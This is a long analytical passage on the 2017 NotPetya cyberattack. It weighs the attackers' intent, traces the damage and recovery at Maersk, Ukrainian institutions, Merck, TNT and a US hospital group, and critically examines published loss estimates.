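The attackers' aim of harming Ukraine is much clearer than their attitude to harm elsewhere. Halstead and Righetti distinguish between results an attacker wants, side effects the attacker foresees, and side effects the attacker doesn't expect. Different writers have put NotPetya's damage outside Ukraine in each of these categories.

*Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), by three economists in the Federal Reserve System, says that NotPetya "inadvertently spread beyond its original target" and reached multinational companies through their Ukrainian subsidiaries. This is background to the paper's study of how losses passed from one company to another, and the economists did not investigate the attackers' motives. The route of infection supports their view, as does the fact that NotPetya did not scan the wider internet. A Vice article,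 *NotPetya ushered in a new era of malware*, argues instead that attackers who knew Ukraine well and had spent months inside M.E.Doc would have known that foreign organisations were exposed, and that there is no evidence they tried to spare them.

The company codes strengthen Vice's argument, because the attackers could have looked up the names of foreign subsidiaries. They had also built the program to spread through whole company networks, so some harm abroad was easy to foresee.

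The extent of the damage was harder to predict. To foresee what happened to Maersk, the attackers would have had to know that a computer in its Odesa office shared a poorly divided network with ports around the world. They are even less likely to have foreseen the infection of Heritage Valley, a hospital group near Pittsburgh. According to the indictment, the group's first computer was infected about two hours after the attack began, through a connection to another organisation's infected network. The attackers kept distributing NotPetya from M.E.Doc's server for another hour, probably without knowing that it had reached an American hospital.

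Others think the foreign damage was the aim. In a Columbia University case study, Steinberg, Stepan and Neary (2021) argue that Russia was punishing both Ukrainian businesses and the foreign companies willing to work with them, as a warning to any country that tried to leave its orbit. M.E.Doc would suit that purpose, since any foreign company with Ukrainian taxes to pay might be using it. The disguise fits less well, because someone sending a warning usually wants the recipient to know who sent it, but these attackers posed as criminals and their government denied everything. Still, a company might conclude that Ukraine was a risky place to do business without knowing who had attacked it. The main weakness is that the case study, though it mentions American intelligence reports, quotes no plan, threat or official's remark in its discussion of intent to show a wish to punish foreign firms.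 Such a wish is possible, but so far it is a guess from the results.

The American and British governments took a position between these two, that the attackers did not care. Prosecutors wrote that the officers acted "regardless of the consequences to innocent parties", and the UK Foreign Office blamed a "reckless release" and an "indiscriminate design". Recklessness is a convenient charge because a government need not prove that anyone meant to hurt its own companies. It also fits the known facts best. The attackers chose a delivery route that led to Ukraine, but the program they sent did not check where it was running. Andy Greenberg's history of the attack, reprinted by ISSP, likewise describes the code as built to spread indiscriminately, though that is true only within connected networks.

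Prosecutors allege that Andrienko, Pliskin and others celebrated the attack on or about the day it happened. If they already knew about the damage abroad, it did not stop them from celebrating. But they may have been celebrating the damage in Ukraine before they heard about the rest, so the allegation does not settle whether they wanted the damage abroad.

### The Russian victims

NotPetya also reached companies in Russia, including the oil producer Rosneft and the bank Sberbank, and the Columbia study adds the gas company Gazprom. Halstead and Righetti give harm to Russian companies as their example of a side effect that the attackers did not foresee. An intelligence service is unlikely to have planned to disable its own country's largest oil company, but the officers may still have seen some risk, since Russian companies also had Ukrainian subsidiaries and partners. If Kovalev did send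 phishing emails to firms in Russia, at least one man in the unit did not regard them as off limits.

The harm to Russia seems to have been small. Tom Johansmeyer, writing for the Irregular Warfare Initiative in 2026, estimated it at roughly $245 million, less than 0.02 percent of Russia's output in 2017. He took the share of revenue that Maersk and Merck had lost, applied it to Rosneft and Sberbank, and kept a fifth of the result because neither Russian company had to stop its main business. He then scaled up the sum to cover about 18 other victims. He concedes that the choice of a fifth is arbitrary, so the figure shows only the likely order of magnitude. The evidence is firmer that Rosneft kept its oil flowing and that no Russian victim reported serious disruption. Johansmeyer concludes that losses on this scale would not have changed Russia's calculations. If he is right, officers who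 foresaw some harm at home could have accepted it, so the Russian victims are weak evidence that the spread was an accident. They are stronger evidence against the idea that the attack was meant as a message, because Russia had no reason to send one to Rosneft.

It is safer to say that NotPetya's makers aimed it at Ukraine than that they designed it to confine its damage there, as Halstead and Righetti claim. Halstead and Righetti point out that a simple change would have let it spread between networks, but its makers may have seen no need for one. The makers also left out a few lines of code that would have checked a computer's regional settings and spared most machines in Copenhagen or Moscow. They could have used the company codes to withhold the malware from foreign subsidiaries, but there is no sign that they did. The distinction between aiming NotPetya at Ukraine and trying to keep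 it there affects how useful it is as evidence about worms whose makers want damage everywhere.

The most likely account, which combines two of the readings, is that the officers wanted to hurt Ukraine, expected some foreign companies to suffer and did not mind, but did not foresee how badly a few would be hit. Halstead and Righetti's suggestion that much of the economic damage may have been accidental fits this account if "accidental" means that the officers did not expect so much harm abroad, but it is wrong if it means that they expected none.

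### The officers' goal and the program's instructions

The attackers had all of these aims, while the program followed a fixed sequence of steps, described in the indictment, from stealing passwords to deleting logs. Its makers had settled every choice in that sequence in advance, and each depended on something the program could check on the spot, such as whether a password worked.

None of those checks had anything to do with Ukraine. NotPetya did not measure how much harm it had done or to whom, so it had no way to detect whether it had succeeded. It kept going inside Rosneft's network, where a person who wanted to hurt Ukraine would have stopped. It also did not search for a way out after it had gone through the local machines, as someone who wanted to hurt everyone would have.

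The officers could not correct NotPetya either, because they apparently had no way to communicate with copies that were already running. They decided what the program would do, which software would deliver it, and when to start and stop distributing it. After that, its spread depended on the passwords it found and on how its victims had connected their networks.

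## What happened inside the organisations hit

Maersk is NotPetya's best-documented victim. The Danish group had 574 offices in 130 countries, ran 76 port terminals and accounted for almost a fifth of the world's shipping capacity. Andy Greenberg's WIRED article *The Untold Story Of NotPetya, The Most Devastating Cyberattack In History* (2018) gives the fullest account of its outage. Maersk's executives declined to comment officially, so Greenberg relied on current and former employees, many of them anonymous. Several managers have since given accounts under their own names, which do not always match his.

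### How one computer in Odesa was enough

A finance executive in Maersk's Odesa office had asked IT staff to install M.E.Doc on a single computer, and according to WIRED, that was the only foothold NotPetya needed in the company. Adam Banks, Maersk's technology chief at the time, later explained in Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk’s tech chief* that one was enough because NotPetya stole the login details of a domain administrator, whose account had rights over the whole Windows network. M.E.Doc ran on a server that Maersk was about to move to the cloud, and the administrator had logged on to it the day before the attack to make an inventory. The login details stayed in the machine after the administrator logged off, and they were the first that NotPetya stole.

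Banks said that Maersk had properly installed Microsoft's patch against EternalBlue. WIRED's sources, however, said that some servers still ran Windows 2000, which Microsoft no longer supported, and that IT executives had complained in 2016 about the company's patching. Both accounts could be true of a network that size. The difference hardly matters, because a patched machine would still have accepted the administrator's login.

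The same executives had also warned that Maersk's network was not divided enough to stop malware in one office from spreading to the rest. The company approved and budgeted for a redesign, but the redesign did not count towards the bonuses of the most senior IT managers, and they never carried it out.

Gavin Ashton, who worked on identity and access management at Maersk, described a related weakness. Sekurak, a Polish security site, quotes him on service accounts, which programs use to log in to other systems. Staff often gave these accounts administrator rights just "to make things work", and several applications would share one account. Ashton mentions two years of pushing for tighter controls. Cluley's *The inside story of the Maersk NotPetya ransomware attack* includes another passage of his account, in which he complains that many organisations fail on the basics. Banks guessed that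 if nobody had held permanent administrator rights, NotPetya would have affected 400 or 500 machines instead of 55,000. Nobody can test that number, but it fits what analysts found in the code about the importance of stolen passwords.

By Banks's account, NotPetya infected those 55,000 PCs and 7,000 servers within seven minutes and then had almost no targets left. In Copenhagen, an IT administrator watched the screens around him go black one after another. Employees ran down corridors telling colleagues to switch off their computers, and jumped over key-card gates that no longer opened. WIRED reports that disconnecting the worldwide network took more than two hours, while Banks says six to eight in Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025*. If he is right about the seven minutes, the shutdown came too late to save many machines. A support team later checked the 3,492 computers in the Copenhagen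 office and found eight working.

Banks's 2025 recollection that everyone had left the Copenhagen office by 11 a.m. cannot be right, because the errors in M.E.Doc's server logs, which mark the start of the attack, begin at 11:11 Copenhagen time. WIRED reports that an executive sent IT staff home at around 3 p.m., which fits the logs.

NotPetya did not reach all of Maersk. In August 2017 the chief executive, Søren Skou, told investors that the attack had affected the container line, the ports and the freight-forwarding business, but had barely touched the energy companies Maersk also owned (*Q2 2017 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2017). The ships' computers, the mainframes, the Linux machines and the central data storage also escaped, which left the company with much more to rebuild from.

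### Ports without computers

About 3,000 trucks arrive at Maersk's terminal in Elizabeth, New Jersey, on a good day. Each driver stops at a gate, where a clerk speaks to him over a loudspeaker and he gets a printed pass showing where to park. Around 9 a.m. on 27 June, the clerks stopped responding. Trucks backed up for miles, and after a few hours the port authority announced that the terminal would stay closed for the day. The same thing happened at 17 of Maersk's 76 terminals, including those in Los Angeles, Rotterdam and Mumbai.

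Maersk's ships could still send files listing what was in their containers, but NotPetya had wiped the terminal software that read those files. Without it, port staff could not plan how to unload a ship carrying thousands of containers. The booking website was down too, so Maersk could not take new orders in the usual way.

Employees improvised by taping paper documents to containers and taking orders through personal Gmail accounts, WhatsApp and spreadsheets. One customer told WIRED of booking 500 containers over WhatsApp. Terminals could read the ships' files again after the first days, but took more than a week to start working at all normally. A freight forwarder said some of the containers he had shipped that day stayed lost in yards and ports for three months.

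Maersk's own figures suggest that most of its trade continued. According to Ti Insight, a logistics research firm, Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said volume fell by only 20 percent and staff handled the remaining 80 percent by hand. Maersk's *Interim Report Q2 2017* (2017) says volumes suffered for a couple of weeks in July. Banks said 95 percent of containers arrived on time because port authorities let Maersk move goods for four weeks without customs clearance and file the papers afterwards. Managers have a reason to make a recovery sound good, and the 95 percent presumably leaves out cargo that Maersk never accepted. The statement about July is the most reliable, since the company made it to investors, who could soon compare it with the next quarter's results.

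Some companies fared worse than the averages suggest. Customers paid for warehouses and last-minute flights, and Maersk reimbursed many of them, but the head of a trucking association in New Jersey said that truckers who depended on Maersk's terminals got nothing. Andy Powell, who became Maersk's security chief in 2018, recalled in Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US firms* that a well-known European clothing retailer had been at risk of running out of stock. But none of the accounts describes a customer or supplier failing and causing others to fail, the sort of chain reaction that would have made the damage unbounded.

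### Why 150 copies were no backup

Early in the recovery, staff found backups of almost all of Maersk's individual servers, made between three and seven days before the attack, but none of the domain controllers. Maersk had about 150 of these, each with a copy of the network's directory, and they constantly exchanged changes to keep the copies identical. If a fire destroyed one controller, its replacement could copy the directory from any of the others.

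Keeping copies of the same data on several domain controllers is good protection when machines break down separately. But every controller connected to the network accepted the same administrator login, which NotPetya had stolen, so it could wipe them all on the same afternoon. That left no working controller on the network to copy from.

Losing the directory made the other backups much less useful. An engineer might restore the booking system to a clean server, but clerks could not log in to it without the directory. Banks also mentioned that the index of the backups had been on a server that NotPetya infected.

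Powell said that NotPetya's makers had designed it specifically to destroy online backups. The code supports only the weaker claim that backup files were among those NotPetya encrypted. Analysts describe no special search for domain controllers in order to destroy them. A copy of the directory on a disconnected disk would have survived.

Maersk also looked into decrypting its machines. Banks called Microsoft, which broke the encryption, but only one computer at a time. Jack Rhysider, who interviewed Greenberg for his podcast Darknet Diaries, says a single key took 22,000 hours of computing. At that rate, Maersk's 49,000 ruined laptops would have needed more than a billion hours. Rhysider also repeats a story that Maersk bargained with the attackers, who told the company they had not expected the program to spread so far. If true, the story would be valuable evidence of what the attackers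 intended. But he names no source, and the attackers' only known mailbox closed on the first day.

### The copy that survived

After calling hundreds of IT administrators around the world, the recovery team found one intact domain controller. According to WIRED, it was in Ghana, where a power cut had taken it offline before NotPetya struck. The team tried to copy its data over the network to Maidenhead, where Maersk was running the recovery, but the connection was so slow that sending several hundred gigabytes would have taken days. Nobody in the Ghana office had a British visa, so an employee flew to Nigeria with the hard drive and handed it to a colleague at the airport, who took it to Heathrow.

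Maersk's managers give a different account. Powell said the server was in Lagos, Nigeria, in a talk covered by Riviera's *Maersk’s chief information security officer shares how the company changed*, and again later in 2019 at a conference covered by Dark Reading. The Daily Swig's *Serendipity intervened to rescue world’s largest shipping conglomerate in 2017*, on the same conference, adds that the server travelled in a first-class seat. Banks also named Lagos and said a 48-hour power cut had kept the server offline. But he remembered the corporate jet collecting the drive and the local administrator who had removed it.

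| Account | Where the copy was | How it travelled | What Maersk faced without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIRED, from staff | Ghana | By hand to Nigeria, then a flight to London | One employee feared that nothing would be recoverable |
| Riviera, from Powell | Lagos | Not described | No recovery |
| Dark Reading and The Daily Swig, from Powell | Lagos | A flight to Copenhagen, in first class | Nothing from which to restart the network |
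| Infosecurity Magazine, from Banks | Lagos | The corporate jet | Up to four more weeks of recovery |

The accounts agree that a single copy of the directory survived in West Africa because of a power cut. A description of an episode of the podcast *The Ransomware Files* supports the claim that only one copy survived. The episode's guests were Ashton and Bharat Halai, Maersk's former head of identity and access management, whose work concerned the directory. Some other retellings add no independent support. Steinberg and colleagues also place the machine in Ghana, but their case study draws heavily on WIRED. CyOTE's *Precursor Analysis* (2025), a study of the Maersk attack for an American programme on industrial security, also relies on published information.

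The published accounts do not settle whether the drive's home was Ghana or Lagos, but Ghana seems slightly more likely. Powell was not at Maersk during the attack and must have heard the story from others. Banks was in charge, but he was speaking eight years later and got at least one other detail wrong. WIRED's version is the earliest, and it also explains how Nigeria came into the story, since managers who heard that the drive was arriving from there could easily have remembered it as the drive's home. But Banks would presumably have known whether the company sent its own jet.

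The more important disagreement is about what would have happened without the drive. Powell said the surviving copy was the only reason Maersk could recover, and that at one point the company faced "an extinction-level event". Banks said it saved up to four weeks. Banks's estimate is more believable, because he ran the recovery and because much of the company's data survived in backups and on systems that NotPetya had not touched. Staff could have rebuilt the directory from scratch, recreating accounts and permissions for almost 80,000 employees. This would have been slow and miserable, and Maersk might have been without normal systems for weeks longer, but it is hard to see why it would have been impossible.

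### Ten days, two months or three

Maersk ran the recovery from two floors of its Maidenhead building, with up to 400 of its own staff and 200 from the consultancy Deloitte. Some slept under their desks. Nobody could use old equipment because it might be infected, so employees bought up the new laptops in the town's electronics shops.

In January 2018 Snabe said Maersk had installed 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days. ITPro reported the claim in *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*, and others have often repeated it. It is hard to reconcile with other evidence. Powell said restoring the directory alone took nine days. WIRED reports that Maersk began returning computers to most of its staff only after about two weeks. Deloitte, in a page advertising its part in the work, says rebuilding the core systems, including more than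 60,000 laptops, took five weeks. Its engineers checked the security of over 1,200 servers in ten days, far fewer than the 4,000 Snabe cited.

Maersk's most important systems were probably working again after about ten days. Some of the people in Maidenhead kept working day and night for almost two months, and Banks said the business took three months to come fully back online. On any of these figures, Maersk repaired most of the damage within months, and so met the third test of bounded damage.

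Large companies could get unusual kinds of help. At Maersk, Adam Banks wanted to send each office a clean copy of Windows on USB sticks, but no shop had enough. Microsoft, IBM and Deloitte sent the software over their own networks to their local offices, where people copied it on to sticks. Maersk also trained sales and support staff to set up PCs so that its engineers could do harder work. In Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec19 Interview*, Banks said that the company had also borrowed specialists from customers, partners and suppliers that had escaped the attack, and that the worst-hit companies had exchanged information.

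Maersk's laptops came back with clean disks, and employees lost whatever they had stored only there, including contacts, notes and family photographs. Skou told investors that the company had never lost any data, only access to it, a claim that may be true of its commercial records.

### Ukraine on the first day and after

NotPetya spread through Ukrainian organisations at least as fast as it had through Maersk. The security company ISSP, which was monitoring some of its clients' networks, saw it bring down a large bank's network in 45 seconds and infect part of a major transport hub in 16 seconds. At Oshchadbank it locked about 90 percent of the bank's several thousand computers. According to WIRED, it hit practically every central government agency, and Volodymyr Omelyan, the infrastructure minister, said the government was "dead". WIRED also lists six power companies, two airports, more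 than 22 banks and at least four Kyiv hospitals among the victims.

An unnamed senior official estimated that NotPetya had wiped a tenth of the computers in Ukraine, which is probably much too high. In a country of more than 40 million people, a tenth of the computers would be at least hundreds of thousands of machines, while Microsoft saw NotPetya on about 12,500 there. Microsoft missed many infected machines, but it would have had to miss nearly all of them for the estimate to be right.

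Greenberg's interview for Darknet Diaries describes how the outage affected Pavlo Bondarenko, an IT administrator at the health ministry. He had disconnected the ministry's network early in the day, before NotPetya could do much damage. On his way home he found that the metro no longer accepted contactless payment. He tried several dead cash machines before finding one that worked, queued for a small amount of cash and bought a token. His grocery shop could not take cards either. The postal service had shut down completely, which stopped money transfers, newspaper deliveries and the pension payments made through post offices.

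NotPetya disabled office computers and payment systems, but much of the equipment behind them kept running. Bondarenko could still take the train home, and Greenberg's accounts mention no power cuts from NotPetya, even though it infected six power companies. Some organisations, such as the health ministry, caused part of the disruption themselves by shutting down their networks to protect them. They could return as soon as it was safe to reconnect, whereas organisations with wiped machines had to rebuild them.

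Oshchadbank was fully working again six days after the attack, much sooner than Maersk. The ministries, hospitals and post offices may not have recovered as quickly. Greenberg covers Ukraine's first day in far more detail than the following weeks, and no minister or IT chief in these accounts describes their recovery in the way Banks described Maersk's.

### Merck, TNT Express and Heritage Valley

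NotPetya temporarily stopped Merck's production of some medicines, and Steinberg and colleagues note that vaccines were among them. Merck later told investors that it had borrowed doses of Gardasil 9, its human papillomavirus vaccine, from an American government stockpile, partly because of the shutdown and partly because demand was higher than expected. The stockpile gave the company time to restart production.

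TNT Express recovered more slowly than Maersk. In July 2017 its owner, FedEx, told investors that TNT's depots were open but staff were doing much of the work by hand. It warned that it might never restore all the affected systems or recover all of TNT's important business data. WIRED reports that some of the data took months to recover. TNT was still having trouble with deliveries in August, by which time Maersk's volumes were back to normal.

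The most worrying case was the American hospital group Heritage Valley. According to the indictment, its staff lost access to patient lists, medical histories, examination files and laboratory records. Its cardiology, nuclear medicine, radiology and surgery systems were unavailable for about a week, and its administrative systems for almost a month. Prosecutors called this a threat to public health and safety but did not identify any patient who was harmed.

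Tom Bossert, the White House's homeland security adviser at the time of the attack, told WIRED that NotPetya had caused no loss of life, and none of the other accounts names anyone who died because of it. But nobody can rule out such deaths. A death from a late scan or a missing test result would look like a death from the underlying illness. To find such cases, researchers would have to compare how patients fared during the outage with similar patients at other times, and Bossert did not say that anyone had done so. There was also some risk outside hospitals. Powell recalled particular concern about urgently needed medicines inside Maersk's containers, which staff had to check by hand because they did not know what was in them.

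### Victims without a spokesman

The number of organisations hit is uncertain. Skou put it at about 7,000 companies worldwide, and Powell at about 600. Powell also said that NotPetya hit every company that filed a tax return in Ukraine, but this cannot be right, because M.E.Doc had far more customers than the police had reports from victims.

Maersk may not have been the worst case. Powell said that two very large American companies had suffered more, but he would not name them or explain how he knew. At another conference in 2019, according to Infosecurity Magazine, he said that many companies bigger than Maersk had been hit harder and had been less open about it. Listed companies had to tell shareholders about serious losses but did not have to explain how their networks had failed, and private companies did not have to disclose either.

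A company's silence could also mean that little had happened. A company with a well-divided network or a recent offline backup might have restored its computers over the holiday and had no reason to publicise the attack. Such firms would be the best evidence that ordinary precautions worked.

The more serious gap in these accounts is the small Ukrainian firms that made up much of M.E.Doc's market. A family business with its books on one computer could not borrow engineers from its customers or give Deloitte an unlimited budget. If it closed after losing its records, it would not publish an annual report disclosing the loss. None of these accounts identifies a company that NotPetya put out of business, but they draw mostly on multinationals and on organisations that could afford security consultants. They are therefore good evidence that big companies repaired most of the damage within months,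 but thin evidence that small Ukrainian firms did.

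## What the loss figures measure

Almost every account of NotPetya puts its cost at about $10 billion, but nobody has published the calculation behind that number. The figure became widely known in August 2018, when WIRED reported that a White House assessment had put the damage at more than $10 billion. Tom Bossert, the former homeland security adviser, confirmed it.

Halstead and Righetti traced the $10 billion figure back to Bossert and found no public calculations. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which countries the assessment covered, or whether it counted lost sales or the smaller sum of lost profits. The White House statement blaming Russia in February 2018 mentioned only "billions of dollars in damage", and press tallies of company losses then stood at around $1.2 billion. That month, the Council of Economic Advisers published a general study of such costs, *The Cost of Malicious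 Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018). Halstead and Righetti take from it a distinction between direct costs, which fall on infected firms, and indirect costs, which fall on their suppliers, customers and consumers. The $10 billion could include one kind or both.

Officials may have known about losses that companies never disclosed, so their figure could be better than any outsider's. But they also had a reason to prefer a high figure, since they were calling NotPetya the costliest cyberattack in history and promising Russia consequences. The number is not more reliable because other writers have often repeated it.

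### What companies reported

Company accounts are a more reliable starting point. Crosignani and two other Federal Reserve economists searched American securities filings and more than 4,500 newspaper articles for listed companies outside Ukraine and Russia that NotPetya had hit. Their study, which the New York Fed published, used eight of these companies.

| Company | Reported cost, $ million | Share of its assets | What the cost includes |
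|---|---|---|---|
| Merck | 670 | 0.7% | Lost sales, manufacturing and repair costs |
| FedEx | 400 | 1.2% | Lost revenue at TNT Express, restoring systems |
| Maersk | 300 | 0.4% | Lost revenue, restoring systems, other exceptional costs |
| Mondelez | 180 | 0.3% | $84 million for investigation and repair, the rest lost sales |
| Reckitt Benckiser | 117 | 0.5% | Losses equal to 1% of annual sales |
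| Nuance | 92 | 1.6% | $68 million of lost revenue, $24 million for repair |
| Beiersdorf | 43 | 0.6% | Apparently sales that moved to the next quarter |
| WPP | 15 | under 0.1% | Costs before insurance |

The eight companies' losses total about $1.8 billion, or half a percent of their combined assets. These losses were painful for the managers responsible, but none threatened a company's survival.

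The total also combines different kinds of loss. Money spent on new laptops and consultants is gone, but a lost sale costs a company only the profit it would have made, and a rival may pick up the customer. Beiersdorf, the German maker of Nivea, said that €35 million of its sales had slipped from the second quarter to the third. That is roughly the $43 million in the table, so most of Beiersdorf's entry may be sales that were delayed rather than lost.

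The loss reported for the French building-materials company Saint-Gobain shows how easily such figures can be inflated. In a statement quoted by Bitdefender, the company said it expected the attack to reduce its 2017 sales by less than €250 million and its operating income by €80 million. An October 2020 draft by Crosignani and colleagues lists its loss as $387 million, which matches the sum of the two amounts converted to dollars. But the fall in operating income already includes the profit lost on those sales, so adding the two amounts counts that profit twice. The company's real loss was closer to $95 million. The economists dropped Saint-Gobain from the 2021 version because they had no data on its customers before the attack.

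Early news reports could also mislead. Fortune's *Cyber ‘Worm’ Attack Hits Global Corporate Earnings* (2017) reported that Mondelez blamed the attack for a 5 percent fall in quarterly sales. On quarterly sales of about $6 billion, that would be around $300 million, far more than the company eventually attributed to NotPetya. Much of the fall must have had other causes. Other companies' first estimates were more accurate. Robert Knake of the Council on Foreign Relations noted that Maersk had estimated its loss at $200 million to $300 million in its second-quarter accounts, and the final figure was at the top of that range.

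### Three figures for Merck

Merck's loss has been reported as $670 million, $870 million and $1.4 billion. The lowest figure covers only 2017 and matches the sum of three amounts in Merck's annual report: $260 million in lost sales, $285 million in extra costs after subtracting some insurance payments, and $125 million for the Gardasil 9 doses it had borrowed, a cost only partly due to NotPetya.

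In the same report, Merck warned that a backlog of orders would reduce its 2018 sales by about another $200 million. Adding that forecast gives $870 million, the figure in WIRED's list of victims. Merck later estimated the effect on 2018 sales at about $150 million, so $820 million would be a better total on this basis.

The $1.4 billion is the loss Merck claimed in its lawsuit against its insurers. Merck had an incentive to claim everything its policies might cover, but to reassure shareholders in its accounts. The policies may also have covered costs that the accounts did not attribute to the attack. Using the claimed loss would raise the eight companies' total to about $2.5 billion, still a quarter of the White House figure.

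### The loss to customers

To estimate how much harm the hit companies passed on, Crosignani and colleagues identified 233 of their customers and 320 of their suppliers in a database of business relationships, then compared these with similar firms that had no such link. In their example, two American companies of similar size make medical equipment. One ships with Maersk and the other with Evergreen, which NotPetya did not hit. If their profits had moved together before June 2017 and the Maersk customer's profits then fell behind, the gap is an estimate of what Maersk's outage cost that customer.

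The economists compared customers of the hit companies with other firms in the same country, industry and size group. They measured operating profit as a share of assets at about 15,800 companies from 2014 to 2018, and allowed for lasting differences between companies. The two groups had followed similar paths before the attack. Afterward, the ratio fell by 1.3 percentage points more among the customers. Other comparison groups gave similar results, between 1.0 and 1.5 points.

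The harm was concentrated among customers with few alternatives. Those with one to four suppliers in the affected company's industry lost 2.9 points, while those with five or more showed no fall. This pattern makes it more likely that the outages caused the loss, since a customer with several suppliers can switch when one is unavailable.

The economists calculated from these results that customers had lost $7.3 billion in profits, four times the $1.8 billion that the hit companies reported. The total of $9.1 billion is close to the White House figure but may not confirm it, because the calculation seems to confuse a drop of 1.3 percentage points in profit as a share of assets with a drop of 1.3 percent in profit, which is much smaller. A company with $100 of assets and $6 of profit would be left with $4.70 in the first case and $5.92 in the second.

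The economists appear to have treated a change in percentage points as a percentage change. By their averages, the customers had combined assets of about $9.1 trillion and made about $560 billion a year in operating profit. The comparison had measured a change of 1.3 percent of assets, which is about $118 billion, whereas 1.3 percent of operating profit is $7.3 billion. For the October 2020 draft, the same calculation from profit gives about $11 billion, near the $10 billion reported there.

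The larger sum isn't believable either. It would mean that an average customer in the biggest size group lost $1.8 billion a year because one of its suppliers was down for a few weeks. The comparison gives a small manufacturer as much weight as a very large one, but most of the dollars are in the largest companies, so an average across companies is a poor basis for a total. Even if the $7.3 billion method were sound, the study's margin of error would run from under $1 billion to about $14 billion.

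The estimate of customers' losses also changed between versions of the study. The first version put them at $15 billion, as Roland reported in *Biggest cyberattack ever caused $15 billion loss to customers* (2020). The October draft put them at $10 billion and the 2021 revision at $7.3 billion, after the economists had enlarged their sample and changed their measure of profit. Crosignani and colleagues published the study in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2023. Halstead and Righetti attribute the same $1.8 billion and $7.3 billion to the journal version, but their page references are to the 2021 paper.

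The study is therefore good evidence that customers suffered and poor evidence of how many dollars they lost.

### Where the losses stopped

The economists also found no significant effect on the customers' own customers or on the hit companies' suppliers. The suppliers could often still deliver their goods or sell them to someone else. Among large companies, NotPetya passed the first test of bounded damage, because the harm reached the immediate customers and was too small to detect beyond them.

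The customers absorbed the loss mainly by running down their cash and other liquid assets and drawing more on credit lines that their banks had already agreed. The banks judged them riskier and charged them more interest, but they were as likely as other firms to pay on time. They did not cut investment, and their workforces grew about as fast as their peers'. Some found additional suppliers in 2017 and seem to have dropped the hit company the following year, a lasting loss for that company and a gain for its rivals.

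The estimated effect on suppliers was not statistically significant, but there may still be a real one. The central estimate was a fall of half a percentage point, and the margin of error includes a fall as large as the one among customers. The database also consists mostly of large listed companies, so it would not include the New Jersey truckers who lost work when Maersk's terminal closed, or a small Ukrainian firm whose bank stopped working.

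Bank lending provided much of the help that companies needed to get through the disruption. *Cyberattacks and Supply Chain Disruptions* (2021), a summary of the study in Liberty Street Economics, says that banks escaped NotPetya and that the result could have been much worse if they had not. This evidently refers to the large American banks whose loans the study examined. NotPetya did hit banks in Ukraine, which suffered most of the infections, so the finding that companies could borrow their way through the disruption may not hold there.

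### How far to trust the totals

Halstead and Righetti argue that the $9.1 billion total may be too high, because a rival's extra sales can offset a company's lost ones and customers who could not buy in July may have bought in September. They also argue that it may be too low, because it omits governments, hospitals and every company in Ukraine. When they adjusted for Ukraine's share of infections and its lower incomes, the total rose to about $17 billion. The adjusted total appears to include more than $4 billion for Ukraine, several times what its finance minister estimated.

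The second method starts from an estimate by the minister, Oleksandr Danylyuk, that NotPetya had cost Ukraine 0.5 percent of its output, or about $560 million. It divides this by an estimated 500,000 infections in Ukraine to get about $1,100 per infection. For other countries, it scales the cost up in line with income, so an infection in Germany counts as 17 times as expensive as one in Ukraine. Multiplying by each country's estimated infections gives a worldwide total of about $2.6 billion.

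The figure of 500,000 infections in Ukraine came from one anonymous expert at a Ukrainian security vendor, who extrapolated from the companies he had helped. It is 40 times the number of machines on which Microsoft detected NotPetya in the country. But an error in the figure may have little effect on the result. Halstead and Righetti seem to have worked out infections elsewhere from each country's share of the total. If so, doubling the Ukrainian number would halve the cost per infection and double the infections abroad, leaving the result unchanged. The main weaknesses are the minister's guess and the assumption that costs rise in line with national income. In the article that quoted Danylyuk, the head of Ukraine's cyber police called such calculations "rather arbitrary".

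Halstead and Righetti give a range of $3 billion to $10 billion and put more weight on the upper end because they trust the customer study more than the minister. The apparent mistake in that study removes much of the reason to favor the upper end. The lower end is easier to support from known losses. The eight companies' $1.8 billion, Saint-Gobain's $95 million and Ukraine's $560 million total about $2.5 billion, without counting private companies abroad or any customers. A total of several billion dollars is therefore likely. Ten billion is possible, but the evidence for it is a figure given without a method and a study whose dollar total does not follow from its results.

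Estimates for earlier worms are even less reliable. Tom Johansmeyer's list, which Halstead and Righetti used to study motives, gives $65 billion for SoBig in 2003 and $67 billion for Mydoom in 2004. If those figures were right, an email worm apparently written to send spam would have done six times as much damage as a state's deliberate wiper. NotPetya would then be little evidence of how much a destructive aim adds to the damage.

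Halstead and Righetti give good reasons to disbelieve these loss figures. Estimates of SoBig's cost at a single congressional hearing in 2003 ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. One source estimates that the Melissa worm of 1999 cost more than $1 billion, but the figure in its author's plea agreement is more than $80 million. Where sources disagreed, Johansmeyer used the highest figure because he wanted to show that cyberattacks cost less than people think even on generous assumptions. Many of the largest numbers came from mi2g, a security consultancy that kept its model secret and stood to gain from the publicity.

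Halstead and Righetti also compared mi2g's trend with a regular survey of several hundred American organisations. Mi2g's figures imply that damage from major attacks rose 46-fold between 1999 and 2003, while losses in the survey rose 1.6-fold. Applying the survey's trend to mi2g's 1999 figure would give about $4 billion for 2003 instead of $120 billion. Many organisations kept quiet about break-ins or could not estimate their losses, but these gaps in the survey would have had to grow enormously in four years to explain the difference. Halstead and Righetti would not be surprised if the estimates from before 2005 were at least ten times too high. With that correction, NotPetya is plausibly the costliest worm on record. They estimate that WannaCry, the next costliest worm with comparable evidence, caused $1 billion to $4 billion in damage.

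### Small for the world, larger for Ukraine

World output in 2017 was about $81 trillion. Ten billion dollars is 0.012 percent of that, or roughly what the world produced in an hour, and the $17 billion estimate is about 0.02 percent. The disputes over method hardly matter at this scale, and NotPetya easily passes the second test of bounded damage for the world economy.

Ukraine's output was about $112 billion, so Minister Danylyuk's estimate of half a percent equals nearly two days of production. As a share of the economy, that is about 40 times the effect on the world. It was a real loss for a poor country at war, but Ukraine's economy still grew by about 2.5 percent that year. Halstead and Righetti's adjustment implies a loss of more than $4 billion, or close to 4 percent of output, which would be comparable to a recession. Such a loss would be hard to reconcile with that growth, so Danylyuk's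 figure is probably nearer the truth.

Dollar totals also understate the harm to Ukrainians. Average income in Ukraine was a tenth or less of that in the other badly affected countries, so the same disruption produced a much smaller dollar loss there. Halstead and Righetti point out that losing $100 hurts a poor person more than a rich one. They think most of the harm to welfare may have been in Ukraine, even though most of the measured cost was elsewhere.

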